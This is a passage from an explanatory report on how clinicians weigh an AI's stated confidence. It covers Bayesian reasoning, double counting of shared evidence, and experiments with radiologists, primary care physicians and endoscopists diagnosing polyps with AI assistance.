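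Unfamiliar images are a harder problem, because the model may be both wrong and confident. Softmax divides 100% among the diagnoses the model has learned, even when the patient has none of them. A good estimate of missing knowledge should be high for unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues tested this with models trained on retinal scans and blood cells. They gave the models images of the same conditions or cell types from other sources, images of types absent from the training data, and chest X-rays, and measured how well each estimate separated these from familiar images. Their method's AUROC was between 11% and 97% higher than that of a deep ensemble, depending on the comparison. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the ensemble scored at most 0.51 in the comparison with the 97% gain, which is essentially no better than random guessing.

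## How clinicians should weigh an AI's stated confidence, and how they weigh AI advice

The third premise is that clinicians will give advice less weight when the AI is uncertain, without discarding good advice in other cases. To judge whether they do this, researchers need to know how much weight each piece of advice deserves. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, if the AI's stated confidence is accurate.

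### Combining the doctor's opinion with the AI's

Suppose a doctor finds a polyp during a colonoscopy. It is either an adenoma, which can turn into cancer, or a harmless growth. The doctor puts the chance of adenoma at 30%, and then an AI classifies the polyp as an adenoma. The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and Bayes' rule multiplies them:

revised odds = doctor's odds × likelihood ratio of the advice

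The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives this advice about adenomas than about harmless polyps. Three assumptions make it easy to work out from the AI's confidence. There are only two possible diagnoses. The base rate is even, so half of all polyps are adenomas. And the evidence is independent, which means that once the true diagnosis is fixed, the doctor's opinion does not help to predict the AI's advice. The likelihood ratio is then the odds that the AI is right:

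likelihood ratio = confidence / (1 − confidence)

If the advice is 90% reliable, the ratio is 9 and the doctor's odds rise from 0.43 to 3.86, a probability of about 79%. If the advice is 60% reliable, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 39%.

| What the doctor knows about the advice | Likelihood ratio | Revised chance of adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| This prediction is 90% reliable | 9 | 79% |
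| This prediction is 60% reliable | 1.5 | 39% |
| The AI is 85% accurate on average | 5.7 | 71% |

A doctor who knows only the average accuracy moves to 71% in both cases, which is 8 points too low for the stronger advice and 32 points too high for the weaker advice. An accurate display would correct both errors, so in theory it should raise trust in some predictions and lower it in others. The weaker advice should still move the doctor up by 9 points. A doctor who ignores it altogether has overreacted to the uncertainty, though this is a much smaller mistake than ignoring the stronger advice.

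The base rate also matters. If 70% of polyps were adenomas, an AI with no information about a particular polyp would give adenoma 70%. A confidence of 60% would then be evidence against adenoma, and a doctor whose own estimate of 30% already accounted for the base rate should lower it to about 22%.

### When the doctor and the AI use the same evidence

Doctors and diagnostic AI often look at the same image, so their evidence is rarely independent. At one extreme, the AI's estimate already takes into account everything the doctor saw, and the doctor should adopt it, whether it is 90% or 60%. At the other extreme, the AI has picked up only what the doctor had already considered, and the doctor should keep their own estimate of 30%.

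Overlap is easier to miss when the doctor and the AI agree. If each puts the chance of adenoma at 80% on independent evidence, the combined probability is 94%. If both have relied on the same feature of the polyp and read it in the same way, the probability is still 80%. A doctor who moves to 94% in that case has counted the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Treating the AI's estimate as independent of the doctor's own can even move the doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose a lung abnormality appears in 20% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of the abnormality at 60%, and the AI gives 40%. Since 40% is twice the base rate, a radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 80%. But if the AI has already weighed everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist should lower it to 40%.

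### Unequal costs and the threshold for action

The doctor also has to decide whether to remove the polyp, and that depends on how bad each error would be. The threshold is:

act if probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting on a suspected disease is a 50% probability that the patient has it. If a miss is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred from professional radiologists' decisions that the median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative.

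At a threshold of 33%, the doctor should remove the polyp in all three rows of the table, so showing the AI's confidence makes the doctor's belief more accurate but doesn't change the treatment. At a threshold of 50%, it does change the treatment. A doctor who sees that the advice is only 60% reliable estimates a probability of 39% and leaves the polyp in place, while a doctor who knows only the AI's average reliability estimates 71% and removes it. Correcting trust therefore affects treatment only when it moves the doctor's estimate across the threshold.

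### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues compared this standard with the behaviour of 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients, with either no other information, the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both the history and the predictions. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and recommended for or against follow-up. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

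On the two main findings, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects offset each other. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average distance from the panel's answer by 4%.

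To find out why, the researchers used data from 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log of revised odds = 0.88 × log of own odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

In the polyp example, Bayes' rule gives both terms a weight of 1. These radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of that weight. A doctor using the radiologists' weights would raise a 30% estimate for the polyp to 46% after the 90% advice and to 35% after the 60% advice. Those results are 11 points apart, but under Bayes' rule they would be 40 points apart.

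Underweighting can't explain why the AI did harm, because a doctor who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but too little, still ends up closer to the right answer than one who doesn't adjust it. The researchers' model fitted the data much better when they assumed that radiologists also made the mistake in the shadow example, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

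These results complicate the case for using uncertainty displays to reduce trust. The radiologists already gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so a display that made them warier of every prediction would lose some of the benefit of the confident ones. Giving less weight to the uncertain predictions should help, but the radiologists could already see which those were because the AI reported probabilities. A radiologist also cannot tell from a figure of 40% how much of the evidence behind it they have already considered.

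The experiment did not include a group that saw the AI's diagnoses without probabilities, so it can't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty. Results also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. The results don't contradict the overreliance in the breast-screening study, because clinicians can give an AI too little weight on average and still give it too much when it is wrong.

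Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For the finding of airspace opacity, they calculated the best way to divide cases if a missed diagnosis is very harmful. Radiologists would read 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

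### Danish physicians diagnosing urinary tract infections

The radiologists might have discounted any unfamiliar source of evidence, whether or not it was an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this by giving physicians the same evidence under two labels. They recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each read six descriptions of fictitious patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and then estimated it again. For some, the result came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records, and for others from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely.

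Both tests had a stated sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, and a negative result divides them by three. A physician who starts with a 50% probability of infection should move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one, whichever test gave the result.

Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by 41% less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. In their comments, they often said they distrusted the tool or worried that they could not see how it worked.

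The researchers also estimated weights, where 1 is again the correct value. Physicians' weights for the dipstick were close to 1 after both positive results (1.07) and negative ones (1.12). Their weights for the AI were 0.87 after positive results and 0.55 after negative ones. Those who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to the dipstick's, but still gave its negative results too little weight. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because medical training teaches doctors that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, and they have no such rule for the AI. The difference also affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds if the result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

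In the last three cases, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. About half the physicians read that the AI had not used the dipstick, and the rest read that it had. For example, with an AI as accurate as before and a dipstick with 70% sensitivity and 50% specificity, two positive results multiply the odds by 2.8 if the AI and the dipstick are independent, but only by 2 if the AI has already made full use of the dipstick. A physician who starts at a 30% probability should move to 55% in the first situation and 46% in the second.

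Physicians changed their estimates by about the same amount whether or not the AI had already used the dipstick (95% confidence interval for the difference, −3.0 to +2.8 percentage points). By Bayes' rule, the average change should have been 7.3 percentage points smaller when the AI had used it. A reminder that the AI had used the dipstick appeared on every decision screen, so the physicians had the information they needed. In similar cases with an equally accurate AI, adding a redundant positive dipstick nearly doubled antibiotic prescribing.

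A general warning about the AI's uncertainty would not help these physicians much. A third of them already ignored the tool, and those who used it gave about the right weight to its positive results. If they trusted its negative results less, they would probably prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics. Double counting evidence is a form of overtrust, but a confidence score would not correct it, because two accurate results can still be based on the same evidence.

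One finding is more encouraging for premise 2. In the last three cases, the stated accuracy varied between physicians, and those who saw higher figures responded more strongly to positive results, so they evidently took the numbers into account. But these figures described the tests' accuracy over all patients, and the AI gave each patient only a positive or negative result, with no confidence level. The physicians also had no experience with the tool and got no feedback on their answers, so their use of it might change with practice.

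### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Even clinicians who weigh uncertainty correctly may not make better diagnoses. An early experiment outside medicine measured both how well people judged when to trust an AI and how accurate their final predictions were. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 laypeople to predict whether people in an American census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction before choosing between it and an AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

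Showing confidence scores changed participants' trust in the AI as intended, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. Without the scores, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Seeing the scores led them to choose it much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to participants and the AI making similar errors. When the AI was confident, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so there were few decisions to change. When it was uncertain, they found the case hard too. Participants were right 65% of the time overall, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even the lowest. Premises 1 to 3 were at least partly met, but premise 4 was not.

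The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by withholding marital status, the most important of the eight facts, from it and telling the participants so. This did not significantly change how often they chose the AI's prediction, or whether the confidence scores improved accuracy. Marital status evidently added little to the other seven facts, since the AI was 83% accurate without it and 84% with it. Extra information gives people little advantage if the AI can infer most of it from the rest.

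This study was small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, and the participants had no expertise. The chest X-ray experiment supports premise 4 better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working alone were more accurate than it was. An ideal combination of their assessments and the AI's predictions would also have been more accurate than the AI alone (an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting the findings, against 0.85), which shows that the radiologists' assessments contained information the predictions lacked.

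*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as independent of their own when part of it is shared. If less than half is shared, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, unless the AI is so good that it should work by itself. If somewhat more is shared, a weak AI makes the person do worse, because the harm from counting the shared information twice exceeds the value of what the AI provides. As the overlap grows further, the range of AI ability in which working together is best narrows and then disappears.

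*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining errors. Accuracy alone does not guarantee that a person and an AI will do better together, because the gain also depends on how much their errors overlap. In tests on real-world forecasting questions, current models did not meet the conditions for a joint gain, and prompting them to make different errors from people had limited effect. Forecasting differs from diagnosis, but the result is a reason to measure the overlap in errors before expecting a benefit from showing uncertainty estimates.

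### Why accurate confidence may still mislead

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a calibrated probability is a sufficient guide to action only for someone who has no further information. A clinician in that position should act on the AI's figure, but also cannot improve on the AI, so premise 4 fails. When the clinician knows something the AI doesn't and can improve on it, the figure is still correct on average over patients with the same AI output, but it may be wrong for those about whom the clinician has a particular opinion.

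Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person never trusts a prediction less because the AI's confidence is higher. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

In a made-up example, an AI gives 100 patients an 80% chance of disease and another 100 a 60% chance, and both figures are accurate. A doctor has already examined all 200 patients and either suspects or doubts the disease in each one.

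| AI's confidence in disease | Diseased among patients the doctor doubts | Diseased among patients the doctor suspects | Diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 of 30 (40%) | 68 of 70 (97%) | 80 of 100 |
| 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 |

This could happen if the AI's 80% confidence comes from a visible mark that the doctor can sometimes recognise as a harmless stain, while its 60% confidence comes from a subtle pattern that the doctor can't see. The doctor's doubt is then strong evidence against disease in the patients with 80%, but worthless in those with 60%. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, a doctor who doubts the disease should treat the patients with 60% and not those with 80%. Hardly anyone would think of doing that, and a doctor who trusts higher confidence more never will.

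Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose adjusting the AI's confidence to account for the doctor's own. In the example, developers would record the doctor's opinion first, then calibrate separately for patients the doctor suspects have the disease and patients the doctor doubts have it. For the doubted patients, the display would show 40% instead of 80%. The chance of disease would always rise with the displayed confidence, so the doctor could safely trust higher figures more. In data from four decision tasks, people tended to decide better where the AI's confidence was closer to having this property, called human alignment.

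*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea directly with a card game. Participants in four groups of about 100 guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile, with help from an AI. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people could see. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that closer alignment went with better decisions. The game required no expertise, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how much it matters in diagnosis.

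Alignment also makes it easier for doctors to learn how to use an AI's confidence. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the AI's confidence that depends on how confident the doctor already is. If doctors have five levels of confidence and the AI has ten, they need to learn five cut-offs, whereas without alignment they may have to learn the right decision for each of the 50 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that learning can be faster with alignment, but they assume that the person finds out the truth after every decision, which clinicians rarely do.

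## Endoscopists' use of AI confidence in diagnosing polyps

Diagnosing polyps is a good test of whether clinicians adjust to an AI's confidence, because a pathologist can later examine the tissue and establish which diagnosis was right. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for these growths in the bowel. Adenomas can turn into cancer, while hyperplastic polyps are usually harmless. A third type, the sessile serrated lesion, can look much like a hyperplastic polyp but can also become cancerous. Judging a polyp's type from its appearance, before any laboratory result, is called optical diagnosis.

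If optical diagnosis were reliable enough, endoscopists could stop sending the smallest polyps to a pathologist. *Artificial intelligence for characterization of diminutive colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) describes two strategies for polyps of 5 mm or less. In "resect and discard", the endoscopist removes the polyp and throws it away without laboratory analysis. In "diagnose and leave", the endoscopist leaves hyperplastic polyps near the end of the bowel in place. Professional societies set a 90% standard for each strategy, measured in different ways, and many endoscopists fall short. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a position statement from the World Endoscopy Organization, cites a large trial in British community hospitals in which optical diagnosis correctly identified 83% of adenomas and correctly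 ruled out adenoma in 74% of other polyps.

Several companies sell AI that suggests a polyp's diagnosis during colonoscopy. According to the *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*, the commercial systems tested in clinical studies can only classify a polyp as neoplastic (an adenoma or cancer) or not. Endoscopists have to infer such a system's confidence from how the answer appears on the screen.

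### Inferring confidence from a changing display

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues studied how well endoscopists use AI confidence in diagnosing polyps. They recruited 21 endoscopists from Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal and Spain. Ten were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and the other 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. Each diagnosed the same 504 lesions twice from video clips of real procedures.

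In the first session, GI Genius, a commercial AI system, drew a green box around the lesion but gave no diagnosis. In the second, at least two weeks later, it also displayed "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no-prediction" or "analyzing", and this output could change from one frame to the next. Endoscopists rated their confidence in their own diagnosis in both sessions. In the second, they also reported what they took the AI's overall diagnosis to be and how confident it seemed, from very low to very high. They received no feedback on which answers were right.

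Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. To find out how they had responded to right and wrong advice, the researchers calculated two odds ratios:

effectiveness = odds of a correct diagnosis with AI advice / odds without it, where the AI was right

safety = odds of a correct diagnosis with AI advice / odds without it, where the AI was wrong

Effectiveness was 3.48, where a value above 1 means that right advice helped, and safety was 0.54, where a value below 1 means that wrong advice did harm. Suppose an endoscopist working alone has an 80% chance of diagnosing a lesion correctly, or odds of 4 to 1. Right advice multiplies these odds by 3.48, to about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If the endoscopist has a 60% chance on another lesion, wrong advice lowers it to 45%. Overall accuracy rose much less than in the first example, partly because advice makes little difference on lesions that almost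 everyone already diagnoses correctly.

If the AI had influenced endoscopists toward its answer equally strongly on every lesion, the safety ratio would have been the reciprocal of the other ratio, 1/3.48, or 0.29. It was 0.54, so wrong advice influenced them less than right advice did. Endoscopists therefore seem to have been somewhat selective, though wrong advice still did harm.

Part of this selectivity could come from seeing the clips twice. Everyone saw them first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it, so any general improvement on the second viewing would raise both ratios. The same two figures would result if the AI influenced endoscopists equally on every lesion and the second viewing itself raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 37%. An improvement that large seems unlikely without feedback, but an experiment with a fixed order can't rule it out.

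Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists using the AI outperformed either endoscopists or the AI alone. The comparison with the AI depends on how its undecided outputs are counted. *Beyond AI advice (2026)*, a later reanalysis of the data, counts them as errors, which puts the AI's accuracy at about 79%. Leaving them out raises it to about 85%. The first count is fairer to the endoscopists, who had to assess those lesions too, but it gives them an advantage of only about one percentage point over the AI.

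### When endoscopists changed their minds

The perceived confidence ratings provide more direct evidence. For lesions where an endoscopist's original diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the researchers counted how often the endoscopist switched to the AI's diagnosis in the second session.

| How confident the AI seemed | AI's accuracy on all such lesions | Disagreements | Endoscopist came round to the AI |
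|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 97 | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 457 | 44% |
| High | 86% | 684 | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 286 | 89% |

The second column shows that the endoscopists' impressions were informative, since the AI was right more often when it seemed more confident. The last column shows that their decisions followed those impressions closely.

Whether endoscopists changed their minds often enough depends on their own accuracy. With only two possible diagnoses, one side must be right whenever they disagree, so whichever is more accurate on a group of lesions will be right in most of the disagreements. Endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, which is between the AI's accuracy in the second and third rows. If their accuracy had been the same in every row, they should have kept their own answer in the first two rows and switched in the last two, as they mostly did. But lesions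 on which the AI has low confidence are probably harder for endoscopists too. If endoscopists were less than 67% accurate on the lesions in the first row, they should have followed the AI even there. In the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than the participants even when its confidence was lowest.

The last column probably overstates the AI's influence. Some people change their answer when they see the same clip two weeks later, regardless of what the AI displays, and because there are only two possible diagnoses, anyone who switches after disagreeing with the AI ends up agreeing with it. Endoscopists also rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they made their final diagnosis, so those who had decided to reject its advice may have remembered it as less confident.

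Endoscopists' confidence in their own first diagnosis was nearly as informative as their impression of the AI's confidence, but it made much less difference to whether they changed their minds. Their first diagnosis was right 64% of the time when their confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its diagnosis in 70% of cases if their original confidence had been very low and in 60% if it had been very high. They may have given their earlier confidence too little weight. But they recorded it at least two weeks before the final decision and rated the AI's confidence in the same session as that decision, so their rating of the AI would be more closely tied to the decision in any case.

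### Experts and non-experts

The AI helped non-experts more, as one would expect from their lower starting accuracy. With it, they performed about as well as experts did without it. Less predictably, experts were worse than non-experts at resisting wrong advice.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (right advice) | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Safety (wrong advice) | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Odds ratio for overall accuracy | 1.15 | 1.61 |

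Experts were more willing than non-experts to accept the AI's prediction when it wrongly called a polyp an adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues think this reflects caution more than gullibility. With the AI's advice, experts caught more adenomas but did not get better at recognizing harmless polyps, while non-experts improved at both. An expert who thinks missing an adenoma is much worse than removing a polyp unnecessarily needs only a little evidence to call a polyp an adenoma, and a wrong prediction from the AI may be enough.

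Experts evidently understood when the AI was unsure. They gave lower confidence ratings on average, both to themselves and to the AI, but in both groups the ratings predicted accuracy. Experts' higher rate of overreliance on wrong advice therefore seems to come from how they acted on the AI's uncertainty.

### Why a steady output may differ from a score

Reverberi and colleagues told the endoscopists in this experiment how accurate the AI was in general, but did not show them a confidence score. The endoscopists took the AI to be confident when it kept the same diagnosis on the screen and unsure when it often gave no prediction, which the researchers compare to noticing hesitation in a colleague. They recommend that manufacturers make the AI's confidence in each case easy to read, and warn that an AI whose apparent confidence is unrelated to its accuracy could mislead doctors.

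A printed confidence number might not have the same effect as a flickering diagnosis, which an endoscopist can see while looking at the polyp, without learning a scale or knowing where the cut-off lies. In a live procedure, flickering might also prompt the endoscopist to clean the lens or try another angle, which could settle the diagnosis. The experiment could not measure this possible benefit because participants watched recorded clips.

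The stability of an AI's output also seems to be informative in the oesophagus. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heatmap, and the researchers called its output stable if the heatmap stayed visible for more than three seconds without a break. The output was stable in 82.2% of cases where endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Most of these harmful changes therefore happened despite an unstable output that could have warned the endoscopists. Roser and colleagues suggest displaying a probability, but they did not test one.

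### Adding a confidence score

van der Zander, Roumans and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, did test a number. Twenty-three endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps. They diagnosed each polyp unaided and immediately saw it again with the AI's prediction, which was either a label alone (benign or premalignant) or a label with a calibrated score from 0 to 100. They then gave a final diagnosis. The AI's advice was mandatory for half of the polyps and optional for the other half.

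Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. Endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI 501 times and then followed it in 183 of those cases (36.5%). They relied on it appropriately in 244 of the disagreements (48.7%), either following correct advice or overruling wrong advice. Showing the AI's confidence score made them less likely to follow its advice, except when the score was above 60.

That rate is close to 50%, but the errors were not evenly divided. We can roughly estimate the split from the published figures. Twenty-three endoscopists each diagnosed 60 polyps, making 1,380 diagnoses, so a gain of 7.3 percentage points is about 100 extra correct ones. If endoscopists changed their diagnosis only to follow the AI, following it must have helped about 100 more times than it did harm. So of the 183 cases in which they followed the AI, it was right in about 140 and wrong in about 40. The other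 cells can be calculated from the 244.

| Estimated number of disagreements | Followed the AI | Overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 140 | 220 |
| AI was wrong | 40 | 100 |

By this estimate, endoscopists followed about 39% of the AI's correct advice and 29% of its incorrect advice, so they were only slightly selective. Underreliance was more than five times as common as overreliance. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, their final accuracy would have been about 85%.

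Endoscopists also leaned toward underreliance in a larger experiment that showed no confidence score. Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists for the optical diagnosis*, had 78 endoscopists look for early bowel cancer in 35 videos, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. The endoscopists kept a wrong answer despite right advice in 10.7% of diagnoses and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 4.7%. This is partly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong, which gave them more chances to reject good advice. Still, a display that makes endoscopists warier of every prediction would mostly address the less common error.

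Endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' experiment followed the AI much more often, in roughly 69% of disagreements. The two experiments used different systems, polyps and timing. An endoscopist may be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis made a moment ago, but may not remember one made two weeks ago.

### When a low score means high confidence

In van der Zander and colleagues' experiment, the AI's score ran from 0 for a benign prediction to 100 for a premalignant or malignant one, so a near-certain benign prediction had a score near 0. An endoscopist who mistook the score for the AI's confidence in its prediction would have distrusted the benign predictions that deserved the most trust.

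The exception for scores above 60 may come from this scale. The same research group built a polyp system called AI4CRP, which scores polyps from 0 to 1. In the feasibility study, van der Zander and colleagues set its cut-off at 0.6, with lower values meaning benign and higher values premalignant. If the trust experiment used the same cut-off, the scores had these meanings:

| Score | Prediction | How sure the AI was | If read as general confidence |
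|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benign | Very sure | Almost no confidence |
| 55 | Benign | Unsure | Moderate confidence |
| 65 | Premalignant | Unsure | Moderate confidence |
| 97 | Premalignant | Very sure | Very high confidence |

If so, endoscopists followed the AI less when it predicted that a polyp was benign, whatever its confidence, rather than when its confidence was low. The summary of van der Zander's (2025) thesis, *Improving optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, supports this reading, reporting that the score increased trust only when it was high and that a high score meant high confidence that a polyp was premalignant or malignant.

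Endoscopists may have misunderstood the scale, which would contradict premise 2, the assumption that clinicians notice and understand the estimate. Or they may have understood it and been careful. Unlike the label "benign", a score of 20 shows that the polyp could still be premalignant, so an endoscopist who fears missing an adenoma may remove it.

*Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 754 small polyps from real colonoscopies. Of the AI predictions that endoscopists accepted, 31.3% of the benign ones were wrong, compared with 10.9% of the neoplastic ones. These figures depend on how common each type of polyp was as well as on the endoscopists' judgement, but they suggest that a benign prediction deserves more scrutiny.

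With a cut-off of 60, the system would label a polyp with a score of 55 as benign. But if the score is calibrated, the polyp has a 55% chance of being premalignant, so it is more likely premalignant than benign. Showing endoscopists the score as well as the label would give them good reason to reject the label, which would reduce their reliance on it and improve the diagnosis.

These explanations predict different results for scores near 0. If endoscopists misread the scale, showing the score should reduce their use of the advice most when the score is close to 0. If they understood the scale and were cautious, the reduction should shrink as the score and the remaining risk approach 0. An endoscopist who used the score perfectly would follow a benign prediction more readily with a score of 3 than with no score. To help distinguish misreading from the other explanations, researchers could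 show some endoscopists a score of 3 and others "97% sure benign" for the same polyp. If the second group followed the advice more often, the first group probably misread the scale.

Benign predictions matter most for "diagnose and leave", because an endoscopist can leave a polyp in place only after deciding that it is harmless. The feasibility study suggests that AI4CRP's scores carry useful information. On blue-light images, the system correctly diagnosed 80.4% of 51 polyps, and a version that withheld its diagnosis near the cut-off correctly diagnosed 89.2% of the remaining 37. If a score makes endoscopists distrust even the highest-confidence benign predictions, they lose the benefit of that information.

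### Optional and mandatory advice

Endoscopists in van der Zander and colleagues' experiment followed the AI more often when its advice was optional than when it was mandatory, and most often when it was optional and came without a confidence score. People may trust advice more when they can choose whether to receive it. But the endoscopists could also have used the optional advice mainly when they were unsure about a polyp, and so been readier to change their minds, even if having the choice did not affect their trust.

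Endoscopists may not ask for optional AI advice when they need it. An endoscopist who is confident but wrong has no reason to consult the AI, even though it might have caught the error. An unsure endoscopist is more likely to ask, but the AI may also have low confidence about the same polyp. Even if endoscopists follow advice more often when it is optional, that doesn't show whether the benefits of optional advice outweigh the missed chances to catch errors.

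### A randomised trial in live colonoscopy

Both experiments took place outside the procedure room. During a real colonoscopy, an endoscopist also has to steer the camera, watch the patient and decide whether to remove the polyp, and AI advice has had less effect in that setting. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a review, concludes that studies during real colonoscopies have not shown a significant improvement in the sensitivity or specificity of optical diagnosis. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, for example, covered 1,827 small polyps in routine practice. Endoscopists who used the AI correctly identified 85.6% of adenomas, no different from those who did not. However, the endoscopists partly chose when to use the AI, so the two sets of polyps may not have been equally difficult to diagnose.

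A trial at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai (NCT07389759) could show whether displaying a probability changes this. According to the registry entry, Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *Impact of CADx on Endoscopists' Histologic Characterization of Diminutive Colorectal Polyps*, the researchers randomly assign endoscopists to diagnose polyps of 5 mm or less during live colonoscopy without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and its probability. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of showing the probability, which the studies of commercial systems cannot do.

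The trial's two main outcomes are pass rates for endoscopists. To pass "resect and discard", an endoscopist must correctly predict, for at least 90% of patients, when the next colonoscopy is due, which depends on the polyps found. To pass "diagnose and leave", an endoscopist must be right in at least 90% of their high-confidence benign diagnoses near the end of the bowel. Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, gives a start date of January 3, 2026 and a planned end date of April 30. Its copy of the entry, last updated in April, contains no results.

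The planned enrolment is 363. The entry describes the participants as endoscopists, but 363 would be unusually many for one hospital, so the figure may refer to patients. If so, each endoscopist might diagnose only a few polyps, and chance would strongly influence who passes.

A probability display could raise the pass rate on the "diagnose and leave" test without correcting misplaced trust. An endoscopist can pass by calling very few polyps benign and being right about those few, so the display could help endoscopists pass by making them reject most of the AI's benign predictions, including correct ones. To show whether the display had corrected misplaced trust, a study would need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

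### Understanding confidence and acting on it

The evidence for premise 2 is better for a steady output than for a score. Endoscopists who watched GI Genius formed impressions of its confidence that matched its accuracy, and experts and non-experts did this equally well. In van der Zander and colleagues' experiment, the score changed how often endoscopists followed the AI, so they must have noticed it. This doesn't show that they understood it, and its scale was easy to misread.

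Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopists came close to meeting premise 3, because they mostly accepted the AI's advice when it seemed confident and rejected it when it seemed uncertain. But every endoscopist saw the same kind of display, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without seeing signs of the AI's uncertainty. They might still have resisted some wrong advice, because they tended to be more confident in their own diagnosis when it was right.

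Endoscopists followed less advice overall when they saw the score. When they and the AI disagree over two possible diagnoses, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong, so a score that makes them overrule more advice improves their accuracy only if more than half of that additional advice is wrong. By the estimate above, the AI was wrong in only about two of every nine cases in which they followed it, so a score that made them overrule advice regardless of whether it was right would have worsened their diagnoses.

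## Tests with dermatologists, radiologists and other image readers

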